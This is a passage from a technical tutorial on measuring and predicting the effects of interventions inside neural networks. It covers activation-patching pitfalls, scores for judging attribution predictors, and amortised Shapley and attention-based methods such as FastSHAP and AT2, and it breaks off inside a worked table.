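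Logit difference is usually the safest numerical label, but it can mislead when you patch clean activations into a run that favours the wrong answer. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a patch that breaks the model pushes its output towards an even split between the two answers, which raises the logit difference and can look like a recovery. Recording the logits of both answers helps catch this.

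The size of the patched component also matters, because the effect of patching a group may not equal the sum of its members' individual effects. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring feedforward layers, and the largest joint effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the largest sums of single-layer effects, respectively. If a predictor is trained on groups of layers, its predictions therefore can't be divided into effects for individual layers.

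To patch a block of layers, Li and colleagues averaged the contrasting prompt's activations over the block and inserted that average into every layer in it. Their labels therefore describe the outcome of an averaged patch, which could differ from the outcome of copying each layer's own activation.

### Interventions that do something unintended

Huang found that a common way of zeroing an attention head doesn't zero the head. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768, then multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes them. To remove the second head, the experimenter has to zero numbers 65 to 128 before the mixing. Zeroing those positions afterwards removes a small part of every head's contribution.

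Huang found the mistake in existing code and compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the prompt lists four words and repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the two versions' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap.

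This error would be hard to notice from a predictor's test results, because the faulty intervention is deterministic. A predictor could learn its effects and score well on held-out labels produced by the same code. Huang's remedy is an automatic test that the intervention sets the chosen head's numbers to zero, changes no others, and leaves the model unchanged after it is removed.

Activation patching can push a model into states that never occur in normal runs, even when the code is correct and every inserted number comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show why in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which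 is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

Leaving the natural range may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which it isn't. The network has three hidden units and chooses class A when their sum is above zero. Natural class A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes to an input from class B:

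$$(0,0,1,0) + (0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5).$$

The three hidden units then have values 0, 0 and 0.5, so the network switches to class A. The switch is due entirely to the third unit, even though the experiment seems to confirm that the patch supplied what makes an input class A. The third unit is always 0 in ordinary runs, so if a predictor takes hidden activations from those runs as input, nothing in that input would reflect the unit's effect on the label.

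Grant and colleagues extended this network to show that a patch can also have a delayed effect. The same patch made the network output class A in some contexts and, in others, an unrelated class C that it would not naturally have chosen. They recommend measuring how far patched activations fall outside the natural range and repeating the patch in different contexts. Someone building a training set could record that distance with each label and check whether the predictor's errors grow with it.

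A third problem arises when the direction to patch is learned. An experimenter can copy an activation's value along one direction instead of copying the whole activation, and learn which direction changes the output most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a standard way to do this. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that patching such a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, even though the whole activation includes that direction.

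In a two-dimensional example, the contrasting prompt changes the activation by (1, 0), and the output score is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole activation raises the score by 1. Copying only the part along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis changes the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the score by 1.207. The score rises more because this also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts. If the score depended only on the second coordinate, copying the whole activation would have no effect, but copying along the best direction would still raise the score by 0.5.

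The excess is large in real models. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median score of DAS was two to three times that of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to training objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect. Across fourteen models, most of it disappeared when they retrained DAS at the last state before the output to match the effect of switching the whole input. Anyone using learned directions as components should therefore also patch the whole activation at the same place. If the direction has the larger effect, the label partly reflects how the experimenter found the direction.

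### Effects that depend on other components

Noising puts contrasting activations into the clean run, as in the definition of the patching effect $\Delta_i$, while denoising puts clean activations into the contrasting run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component that reads from two others, A and B. If it needs both, noising A breaks the output, but denoising A restores nothing because B is still wrong. If either is enough, noising A does nothing because B still works, while denoising A restores the output.

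Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for this difference. Write $F(r, m)$ for the score when the model runs on prompt $r$ with the component's activation taken from prompt $m$. With $x$ as the clean prompt and $x'$ as the contrasting one, the loss from noising and the gain from denoising are

$$N = F(x,x) - F(x,x'), \qquad D = F(x',x) - F(x',x').$$

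$N$ is the patching effect with its sign reversed, so it is positive for a component that helps. The interaction $I = N - D$ measures how much more the component matters when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. If the score is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, A has $N = 1$, $D = 0$ and $I = 1$ when both inputs are necessary, and $N = 0$, $D = 1$ and $I = -1$ when either is enough.

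Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, using contrasting prompts with three unrelated names. Head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) copies the correct name to the output. Its denoising gain was 2.575, the largest of any head, but its interaction was −2.281, so its noising loss was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Four backup heads with a similar function ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. A predictor trained on noising labels would learn to predict small effects for most of these heads.

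The opposite happened with nine heads that help the model detect a repeated name. Noising placed all nine among the top 26, while denoising placed only one of them there. Their gains from denoising were close to zero because a prompt with three different names has no repeated name for them to detect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe effects like these as inflated by interaction. That is fair if the label is supposed to measure a head's separate contribution. But removing one of these heads from the clean run does lower the score by the full noising loss, so the noising label is correct for predicting that experiment.

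Interactions tend to be larger when the two prompts differ more. For smooth functions, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$I = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the score. If any of these is zero, so is the interaction. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differed by one word, and 0.919 for IOI with the two names swapped. It was 0.509 for IOI with three unrelated names, and fell to 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium.

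Similar prompts make labels easier to interpret, but they can hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads in the group of nine ranked in the top 26 under noising, though one of them ranked second with unrelated names. A training set could include both kinds of contrast if the predictor also receives the contrasting activation and can distinguish the two kinds.

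When several components are patched at once, their effects can interact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the known IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because those heads then pushed the model towards the wrong name. Predicting one fixed effect for the 118 heads would therefore be wrong in at least one of these cases.

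A predictor could do well on artificial models without being able to handle interactions between a component and the rest of the model. Of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, 99 had practically no such interactions.

### Four scores and a worked example

The predictor also needs a score that matches its use. For $n$ components with measured effects $\Delta_i$ and predictions $\hat\Delta_i$, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss:

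$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\Delta_i - \hat\Delta_i|.$$

R² compares the squared errors with those from always predicting the average effect $\bar\Delta$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \hat\Delta_i)^2}{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2}.$$

A perfect predictor has an R² of 1. Predicting the average every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions on sets. The experimenter ablates $m$ random sets and measures the output $f$ after each. If $v^{(j)}$ lists which components stay (1) and which go (0) in set $j$, and $\tau$ holds the predictor's scores, then

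$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(v^{(j)})\}_{j=1}^m,\; \{\tau \cdot v^{(j)}\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. In other words, the LDS checks whether adding up the scores of the remaining components puts the outcomes in the right order. Adding up the scores of the ablated components and comparing the total with the drop in output gives the same result.

The LDS comes from research on training data. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), each set is a subset of the training examples, and measuring an outcome means retraining the model. Retraining is partly random, so the paper corrects the LDS for noise, whereas ablating a fixed model normally gives the same result each time.

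Top-$k$ drop tests only the components that the predictor ranks highest. The experimenter ablates the top $k$ together and measures how far the output falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the output as the log-probability of the original response and set $k$ to 5.

In an invented example, ablating components A, B and C individually lowers the score by 4, 2 and 1. B and C back each other up, so ablating both lowers the score by 11 instead of 3. A doesn't interact with either, so ablating A and B lowers it by 6, A and C by 5, and all three by 15. The table compares four predictors, using the single effects to compute MAE and R² and all eight possible ablation sets to compute LDS.

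| Predictor | Scores for A, B, C | MAE | R² | LDS | Top-2 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact single effects | 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 6 |
| One fifth of the true size | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.87 | −1.88 | 0.86 | 6 |
| Nearly right, but B and C in the wrong order | 3.5, 1.4, 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 5 |
| Average effect over all sets | 4, 6, 5 | 2.67 | −5.86 | 0.93 | 11 |

The second predictor is as good as the first on LDS and top-2 drop, yet its R² is well below zero. Someone using it to find every component with an effect above 1 would find none, although there are two. So a high LDS doesn't justify treating the scores as effect sizes.

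The fourth predictor has the worst MAE because it predicts the average damage across different sets of ablations instead of the damage from a single patch. The damage from ablating B is 2 if C is present and 10 if C is gone, which averages to 6. Shapley values, another way of averaging over sets, give the same three numbers here. This predictor is the only one that identifies the most damaging pair, B and C, but it would be a poor replacement for a sweep of single patches.

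Even the exact single effects have an LDS below 1, because they predict that losing B and C will have a smaller effect than losing A. A low LDS can therefore come from adding up scores when the real effects don't add. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example involving training data. One model's direct predictions for whole sets had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the measured outcomes, but reducing the model to one score per group of training examples and adding those scores gave an LDS of 0.386. If a predictor takes a whole set as input, its set predictions should be tested directly.

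Errors of scale are easy to repair. Multiplying the second predictor's scores by five makes them exact, and a single real patch is enough to find that factor. With a real predictor, the factor may differ between prompts or layers, so checking it requires measured effects from several prompts and layers.

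## Getting training labels from few interventions

Producing the labels usually takes more computation than any other part of training a predictor. The predictor can learn without a full sweep of every training prompt, because individual labels can be quite wrong as long as their errors average out to zero.

### Copying a slower method

Early learned explainers copied a slower method, which researchers first ran in full on every training input. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, removed one input feature at a time, such as a block of pixels, and measured how much the studied model's loss rose. They then converted the increases $\Delta\varepsilon_i$ into shares of the total,

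$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta\varepsilon_i}{\sum_j \Delta\varepsilon_j},$$

and trained a second network to predict the shares. For $N$ inputs with $p$ features each, the labels take $N(p+1)$ runs: one ordinary run per input and one for each removed feature.

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on a classifier that distinguishes gorillas from zebras. They masked the 30% of pixels that each explanation method ranked highest. Masking CXPlain's top pixels reduced the classifier's confidence more than masking those from LIME, the best competing method, which fits a simple model to each image separately.

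CXPlain's labels come from real ablations, but dividing each increase in error by the total discards the size of the effects. Increases of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give the same shares as increases of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The shares also stop making sense if an ablation reduces the error. Changes of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 give shares of 75%, 37.5% and −12.5%. This target would therefore suit attention heads badly, because some heads make the correct answer less likely.

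Most later work predicts Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total effect among the components that produce it. Write $v(S)$ for the output score when the components in set $S$ are intact and all others are ablated. With $d$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

This is the average change in the score from restoring component $i$, taken over every order in which the components could be restored.

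Suppose the score is 0 with heads A and B both ablated, 6 with only A intact, 4 with only B intact, and 8 with both intact. Restoring A first adds 6, and B then adds 2. Restoring B first adds 4, and A then adds 4. Each head's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, 5 for A and 3 for B, and these add up to the total effect of 8. Ablating one head at a time from the intact model lowers the score by 4 for A and 2 for B, which add up to only 6 because the heads are partly redundant.

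Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of components, and the number of subsets doubles with each added component, so researchers estimate the values from random orders or random subsets. In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) trained networks to predict such estimates, as well as integrated gradients, for four text classifiers. Each predictor was a copy of the classifier with a new output layer that gave every input token a score. The training loss was the squared difference between the predictor's score and the slower method's score.

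Labeling the training data took far longer than running the predictors. For a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, explaining about 10,000 test examples took 48 hours with the slower method and two minutes with the predictor, but labeling just under 100,000 training examples had taken more than 600 GPU-hours. Schwarzenberg and colleagues say the predictor quickly makes up for its training time, but they count only the hours spent fitting the network. With labeling included, the predictor saves time overall only after explaining about 125,000 new examples. If each label takes as much computation as a full explanation, a predictor must explain more inputs than it was trained on before it saves any computation.

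Schwarzenberg and colleagues also point out that such a predictor can be no more faithful than the method it copies. It can also be less faithful. In one film review, the predictor gave "tormented" a strongly negative score, though integrated gradients gave the word little importance. They suspect that the predictor had learned the usual effect of such words and applied it where it didn't hold.

One of their results suggested that labels could take less computation. For a classifier that detects paraphrases, the target was a Shapley estimate from 20 random orders, and the predictor came closer to it than the slower method did with 19 orders. If the 19 orders were drawn separately from the 20, the 19-order and 20-order estimates each had their own random errors, while the predictor had averaged over the errors in thousands of labels.

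### Why noisy labels work and biased labels don't

In the two-head example, a single random order gives A a label of either 6 or 4, and the correct value is 5. If the predictor outputs $c$, its average squared error over the two equally likely labels is

$$\tfrac12(c-6)^2 + \tfrac12(c-4)^2 = (c-5)^2 + 1.$$

The best output is 5, even though no label is ever 5. The noise adds 1 to the loss whatever the predictor outputs.

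The same holds in general. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction for prompt $x$ and $\Delta(x)$ the true effect. Let the label be $\Delta(x) + b(x) + \epsilon$, where $b(x)$ is a systematic error and $\epsilon$ is random noise that averages zero for every prompt. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \Delta - b - \epsilon)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \Delta - b)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}[\epsilon^2].$$

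The cross term, $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-\Delta-b)\,\epsilon]$, is zero because $\epsilon$ averages to zero whatever the prediction is. The last term doesn't depend on $f$, so noise doesn't change the best predictor. But the first term is smallest when $f = \Delta + b$, so the predictor learns the systematic error along with the effect.

The loss does not show whether the labels are biased. If a labeling mistake lowered both of A's labels by 1, the loss would be $(c-4)^2 + 1$. The predictor would learn to output 4 instead of 5, and its minimum loss would still be 1.

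Covert and colleagues derive a bound that covers both kinds of error. If $\tilde L$ is the squared loss against the labels, $L$ the squared loss against the true effects, $N$ the noise variance and $B$ the average squared bias, then

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tilde L - N} - \sqrt{B}\Big)^2 \le L \le \Big(\sqrt{\tilde L - N} + \sqrt{B}\Big)^2.$$

When training reduces $\tilde L$ to its minimum, $N$, the remaining error is $B$, which is zero if the labels are unbiased. Noise still slows training. For a linear predictor trained by stochastic gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess loss. The bound increases with the noise variance and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps. When noise dominates, doubling its variance can therefore require about twice as many steps.

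The argument depends on squared loss. Suppose a backup head has an effect of 0 in three quarters of random ablations and 8 in the remaining quarter, where its partner is also ablated. Training with squared loss moves the predictor toward the mean, 2, but absolute loss moves it toward the median, 0, and adding more labels doesn't change that.

Patching one head from one chosen prompt normally gives the same result every time, so that label has no noise. Labels are noisy when the target is an average, such as the effect over many contrasting prompts or many sets of ablations, and the experimenter measures only a few of the cases. For single-patch effects, the experimenter can save compute by patching a few random components on each prompt and computing the loss on those alone. Over many prompts, this gives the same average gradient as patching every component, apart from a constant factor.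 If the experimenter selects some components more often than others, they must divide each component's loss by its probability of selection to keep this true.

Gradient estimates can provide labels without running each intervention, but many of their errors are systematic. For example, attribution patching repeatedly underestimates the effects of patching saturated attention. A predictor trained on its output would learn to underestimate them too, and adding more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

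### What noisy training achieved

Covert and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier, with each image divided into 196 patches. They estimated Shapley values with KernelSHAP, a standard method that masks random subsets of the patches and fits the scores by regression. They used a million masked runs per image for the reference values and 512 per image for the noisiest training labels.

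The predictions were much more accurate than the labels. They matched the accuracy of KernelSHAP run with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the labels used about a tenth as many. KernelSHAP has a slight bias that shrinks with more samples. When Covert and colleagues took labels from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a larger bias, the predictor did poorly, as the theory implies.

They also compared the two approaches at equal computation. Direct estimation used 2,440 masked runs per image, while the predictor's labels used 2,257 and its training used the remaining computation. The predictor had lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the dataset.

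The gain was also large for estimates of how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs, estimates from five samples had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values, and a predictor trained on those estimates reached 0.81. The method helped less with LIME scores and Banzhaf values (a relative of Shapley values that weights all subsets equally), because their scale varied more across inputs. Patching effects could cause the same difficulty if they are much larger on some prompts than on others.

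### Few prompts or many?

A fixed number of interventions can produce accurate labels for a few prompts or noisy labels for many. Covert and colleagues leave open which is better in general, but a simple case has an exact answer.

Suppose the aim is to estimate one head's average Shapley value over a task. Each prompt needs two fixed runs, one with everything intact and one with everything ablated. Each random ablation then takes one more run and gives one unbiased, noisy label. The head's true value varies between prompts with standard deviation $\tau$, and the labels for one prompt vary around its true value with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n$ prompts and $m$ random ablations on each, the variance of the estimated average is

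$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right).$$

More ablations per prompt reduce only the second part, while more prompts reduce both. If each prompt needs a fixed $c$ runs in addition to its ablations, the best number of ablations per prompt is $m = (\sigma/\tau)\sqrt{c}$. The table shows four ways to divide 10,200 runs when $\tau = 3$, $\sigma = 6$ and $c = 2$ (the numbers are invented).

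| Random ablations per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.306 |
| 10 | 850 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 2,040 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 3,400 | 0.115 |

Three ablations per prompt works best here, and using 100 triples the error. Varied prompts matter even more when the network has to learn how effects change from prompt to prompt. More ablations per prompt make sense when suitable prompts are scarce, when each prompt takes a lot of work to set up, or when the labels are so noisy that training becomes unstable.

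Test labels need to be more accurate than training labels, because noise in them makes a good predictor look bad. With three ablations per prompt, the labels in this example have a variance of 9 from real differences and 12 from noise. Even a perfect predictor would have an R² of only 9/21, or 0.43. It is better to run many interventions on each of a small set of test prompts.

### FastSHAP: training on the ablations themselves

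Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, dispensed with stored labels altogether. Their method uses the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. Give every component a score, add up the scores of the components left intact, and compare the total with the measured output. Over all subsets except the empty and full ones, Shapley values minimise the weighted squared error

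$$\sum_S w(S)\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

provided that the scores add up to the total effect, $v(\text{all}) - v(\varnothing)$. KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each input. FastSHAP trains one network to solve it for all of them:

1. Choose a training input at random, and a random subset of its features, with probability proportional to $w(S)$.
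2. Have the network predict a score for every feature.
3. Run the studied model with only the chosen subset intact.
4. Add up the predicted scores for that subset and compare the total with the measured change in output.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference, and repeat.

Every training step therefore uses a real ablation, but none requires a fully computed Shapley value. AT2 is also trained on the outcomes of random ablations rather than on precomputed scores.

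FastSHAP needs the constraint on the total. In the two-head example, the objective covers only the subsets A alone and B alone, so it is proportional to $(6-\phi_A)^2 + (4-\phi_B)^2$. Without the constraint, the scores that minimise it are 6 and 4, which add up to 10 instead of 8. FastSHAP can correct this by splitting the excess equally between the heads, which lowers each score by 1 and gives the true values, 5 and 3. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction always brings the scores closer to the true Shapley values. It requires the total effect, which takes two runs to measure. Alternatively, training can penalise scores that add up to the wrong total.

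A single subset gives a very noisy gradient, so Jethani and colleagues used several per input and paired each subset with its complement. On four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, the other methods needed at least 200 model runs per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the original KernelSHAP needed at least 600.

Jethani and colleagues couldn't compute the true Shapley values for images, so they removed the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. FastSHAP did best of the eight methods on both image datasets. When they kept only the highest-ranked regions, a version of KernelSHAP did better than FastSHAP. CXPlain did worse than FastSHAP on both tests.

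The number of images FastSHAP must explain to make up for its training time depends on the method it replaces. On CIFAR-10, training took 694 minutes, and explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 images, so FastSHAP breaks even after about 1,500. GradCAM, a gradient method, took 0.38 minutes, so breaking even against it takes about two million images. FastSHAP was clearly better than GradCAM at finding the regions whose removal hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.42 against 0.52 (lower is better), but the two were almost equal on the other image dataset, at 0.51 and 0.52.

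Most classifiers behave unpredictably on partly masked inputs, so by default FastSHAP trains a surrogate, a copy of the classifier adapted to handle them, and takes its ablation results from the surrogate. Those results describe what the remaining features reveal about the original output. They may differ from what the original model does when its input is masked, which would be a problem for research on the model's internals. FastSHAP was equally accurate on one dataset without the surrogate, so anyone predicting real interventions can leave it out.

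### Trouble with language models

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) adapted FastSHAP to BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. The GPU had to hold both the studied model and the predictor, which left room for only one text at a time, with 32 random subsets. Training was unstable and, after an extensive search for workable settings, took three days on an A100 data-centre GPU.

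The results were poor. The table gives the rank correlation with a reference estimate made from 25 random orders per text. The two tasks were judging whether a review is positive and judging how two sentences relate.

| Method | Reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predictor trained on stored labels | 0.61 | 0.42 |
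| Second run of the reference method | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Yang and colleagues developed the predictor in the fourth row. They computed the reference estimate for every training text, then trained a second BERT to predict these estimates, using squared loss. This second BERT explained a text in under 50 milliseconds.

Yang and colleagues blame the 32 subsets, because KernelSHAP is unreliable with so few samples. But unreliable labels alone shouldn't ruin a predictor, since random errors average out over training texts. The more likely cause is the combination of very noisy gradients and a batch of one text, where noise slows training most.

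The two methods also used very different amounts of computation. The reference method took 184 seconds per review, so labeling the 20,000 training reviews at that speed would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, compared with 72 for training FastSHAP. Performance was already good with 5,000 reviews, but labeling those would still take about 255 GPU-hours. The experiment shows that stored, accurate labels can work where FastSHAP fails, but not that they are the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

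Storing labels computed from few interventions combines the advantages of both methods. The experimenter runs the interventions first and saves the results, so the studied model doesn't have to share a GPU with the predictor, and training can use large batches. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) proposes a suitable label in a method called SimSHAP. The method turns the output for each random subset into an unbiased estimate of every component's Shapley value, and trains the predictor to minimise the plain squared difference between its predictions and these estimates.

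In the two-head example, running the model with only A intact gives labels of 10 for A and −2 for B. Running it with only B intact gives 0 and 8. Each pair is far from the true values of 5 and 3, but the average of the two pairs matches them. Each pair adds up to 8, so SimSHAP needs no separate constraint on the sum. Zhang, Tian and colleagues show that FastSHAP and SimSHAP estimate the same values and differ only in how they weight the errors.

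Covert and colleagues extended the approach to any unbiased estimate. With equal computation, their image predictor was about as accurate as FastSHAP. Schinagl and colleagues' 2026 method for image models relies on real model outputs, as FastSHAP does, but uses attribution maps to guide which parts of the image to perturb.

### Labels from simulated systems

Labels can also come from simulations, where the experimenter knows the causes because they wrote them. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to predict the effects of interventions from tables of ordinary data. Unlike in patching, the table describes some part of the world, such as customers and their purchases, and there is no network under study to intervene on.

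For each training example, they generated a random structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes. They drew a table of data from it and then calculated what would happen to the outcome $Y$ if someone set each variable $X_i$ one standard deviation above or below its mean:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_i = -1)]}{\sigma_Y}.$$

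Here "do" means setting the variable to a value rather than observing it at that value, and $\sigma_Y$ is the outcome's standard deviation. A transformer with 14 million parameters learned to predict every $\tau_i$ from the table alone.

With squared loss, the best prediction is again an average, in this case the mean effect over all simulated systems that could have produced the table, weighted by how likely each one is. This mean may not match the effect in any of those systems. Suppose two normally distributed variables, X and Y, have a correlation of 0.6. If X causes Y linearly, the effect of X on Y is 1.2, while if Y causes X, it is 0. The data look identical in both cases, so if the two were equally common in training, the best prediction is 0.6.

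Such training transfers to a real system only if the simulations include systems like the real one and all the simulated systems that fit the data give the same effect. Flaxman and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and some technical ones, the ideal predictor's estimates approach the true effects as the table gets longer. A finite network may be less accurate than the ideal predictor.

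The experiments largely matched the theory. On new simulations with five variables, predicted and true effects had a correlation of 0.98 for linear systems with non-normal noise, where the direction of cause can be determined from the data. The correlation was 0.79 with normal noise, which often leaves the direction ambiguous, and 0.83 when hidden variables affected several columns. Using each column's correlation with the outcome as the predicted effect gave correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 on these three tests.

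FADO transferred less reliably to real data. In hand-built simulations where the outcome caused another column, FADO correctly gave that column an effect of zero. Flaxman and colleagues then added a noisy copy of the outcome as a column in data from a randomised marketing trial. Changing that column could not affect the outcome, but FADO gave it an effect of 1.03. It gave the marketing email, which was randomly assigned to customers, an effect of −0.01, below the trial's own estimate. FADO did better on 124 other randomised trials without added columns, where its estimates correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects.

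Size was also a problem. On tables with 64 variables and many causal links, the correlation was 0.27 for the main model and 0.36 for one trained on tables of that width. These correlations rose to 0.69 and 0.76 when each variable had fewer causes. A language model has thousands of heads and neurons, with many connections between them.

A similar approach to patching would train a predictor on small networks with known mechanisms and then apply it to a larger one. The main risk is that the small networks are too simple. For example, a predictor trained on transformers compiled from known programs would learn mostly from effects that add up, unlike those in the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small. But someone studying a network can always intervene on it, unlike an economist with a table of past data. A few hundred real patches on the larger network would show whether the training had transferred,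 and could also serve as labels for correcting the predictor.

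## Fitting a linear predictor on attention weights

One of the simplest predictors of intervention effects is a weighted sum of attention weights, with one learned coefficient for each attention head. AT2 uses such a sum to estimate how much a language model's response depends on each part of the prompt, and the later system vStream does the same for regions of an image. Both predict the effect of hiding part of the input, which is easier to understand than patching an internal component. The process of collecting labels, training and testing would be much the same for a predictor of patching effects.

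### Fitting a new model for every response

AT2 is meant to replace the example-specific surrogate, a simple model of ablation effects that an experimenter fits from scratch for one response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed the best-known version for language models. ContextCite splits the context into sources, usually sentences, and removes each one with probability one half. It then records the probability $p$ that the studied model assigns to its original response. After 32 to 256 such ablations, it fits a linear model:

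$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the weight $w_i$ becomes the source's score. The left-hand side is the logit of the probability because a logit, like a sum of scores, can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

ContextCite can use fewer ablations than there are sources because most responses depend on only a few sentences. It fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of them to zero. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, compared with 98 for removing each sentence separately. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports linear datamodeling scores (LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes over random sets) of 0.83 to 0.94 for ContextCite on two 8-billion-parameter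 models.

The weights apply only to the sentences of one context, so the next response needs at least 32 more runs. Newer surrogates also need new runs for each response. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) fits a linear model to the steps of a reasoning trace. By default, the method removes one step at a time and measures the effect on every later step, so a trace with 100 steps takes about 100 runs.

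### AT2's features, labels and loss

AT2 predicts the scores from attention weights instead of fitting them separately for each response. Let $A_{\ell h}(i,j)$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to prompt token $i$ when the model generates response token $j$. For a response $Y$ and a source $s$, each head supplies one feature:

$$a_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j \in Y}\sum_{i \in s} A_{\ell h}(i,j).$$

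This is the total attention that the head gives the source, averaged over the response. The source's score is a weighted sum of these features, and the prediction for an ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources that stay:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s), \qquad \hat f(v) = \sum_i v_i\,\tau(s_i).$$

AT2 learns only the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, one per head. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 1,024 coefficients, which are the same for every prompt.

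The labels come from random ablations like ContextCite's, except that AT2 hides a source by masking attention to its tokens in every layer and head. For one training example with $m$ ablations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\rho\Big(\{\hat f(v^{(j)})\}_{j=1}^m,\; \{\operatorname{logit} p(v^{(j)})\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. Training minimises the average of this loss over many examples.

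Suppose a context has three sentences, A, B and C, and the studied model has two heads. Head 1 gives the sentences attention weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and head 2 gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The next table shows invented results for four ablations.

| Sentences kept | Probability of the response | Logit | Head 1 alone | Average of both heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95.3% | 3 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
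| B and C | 99.3% | 5 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 50.0% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A only | 4.7% | −3 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

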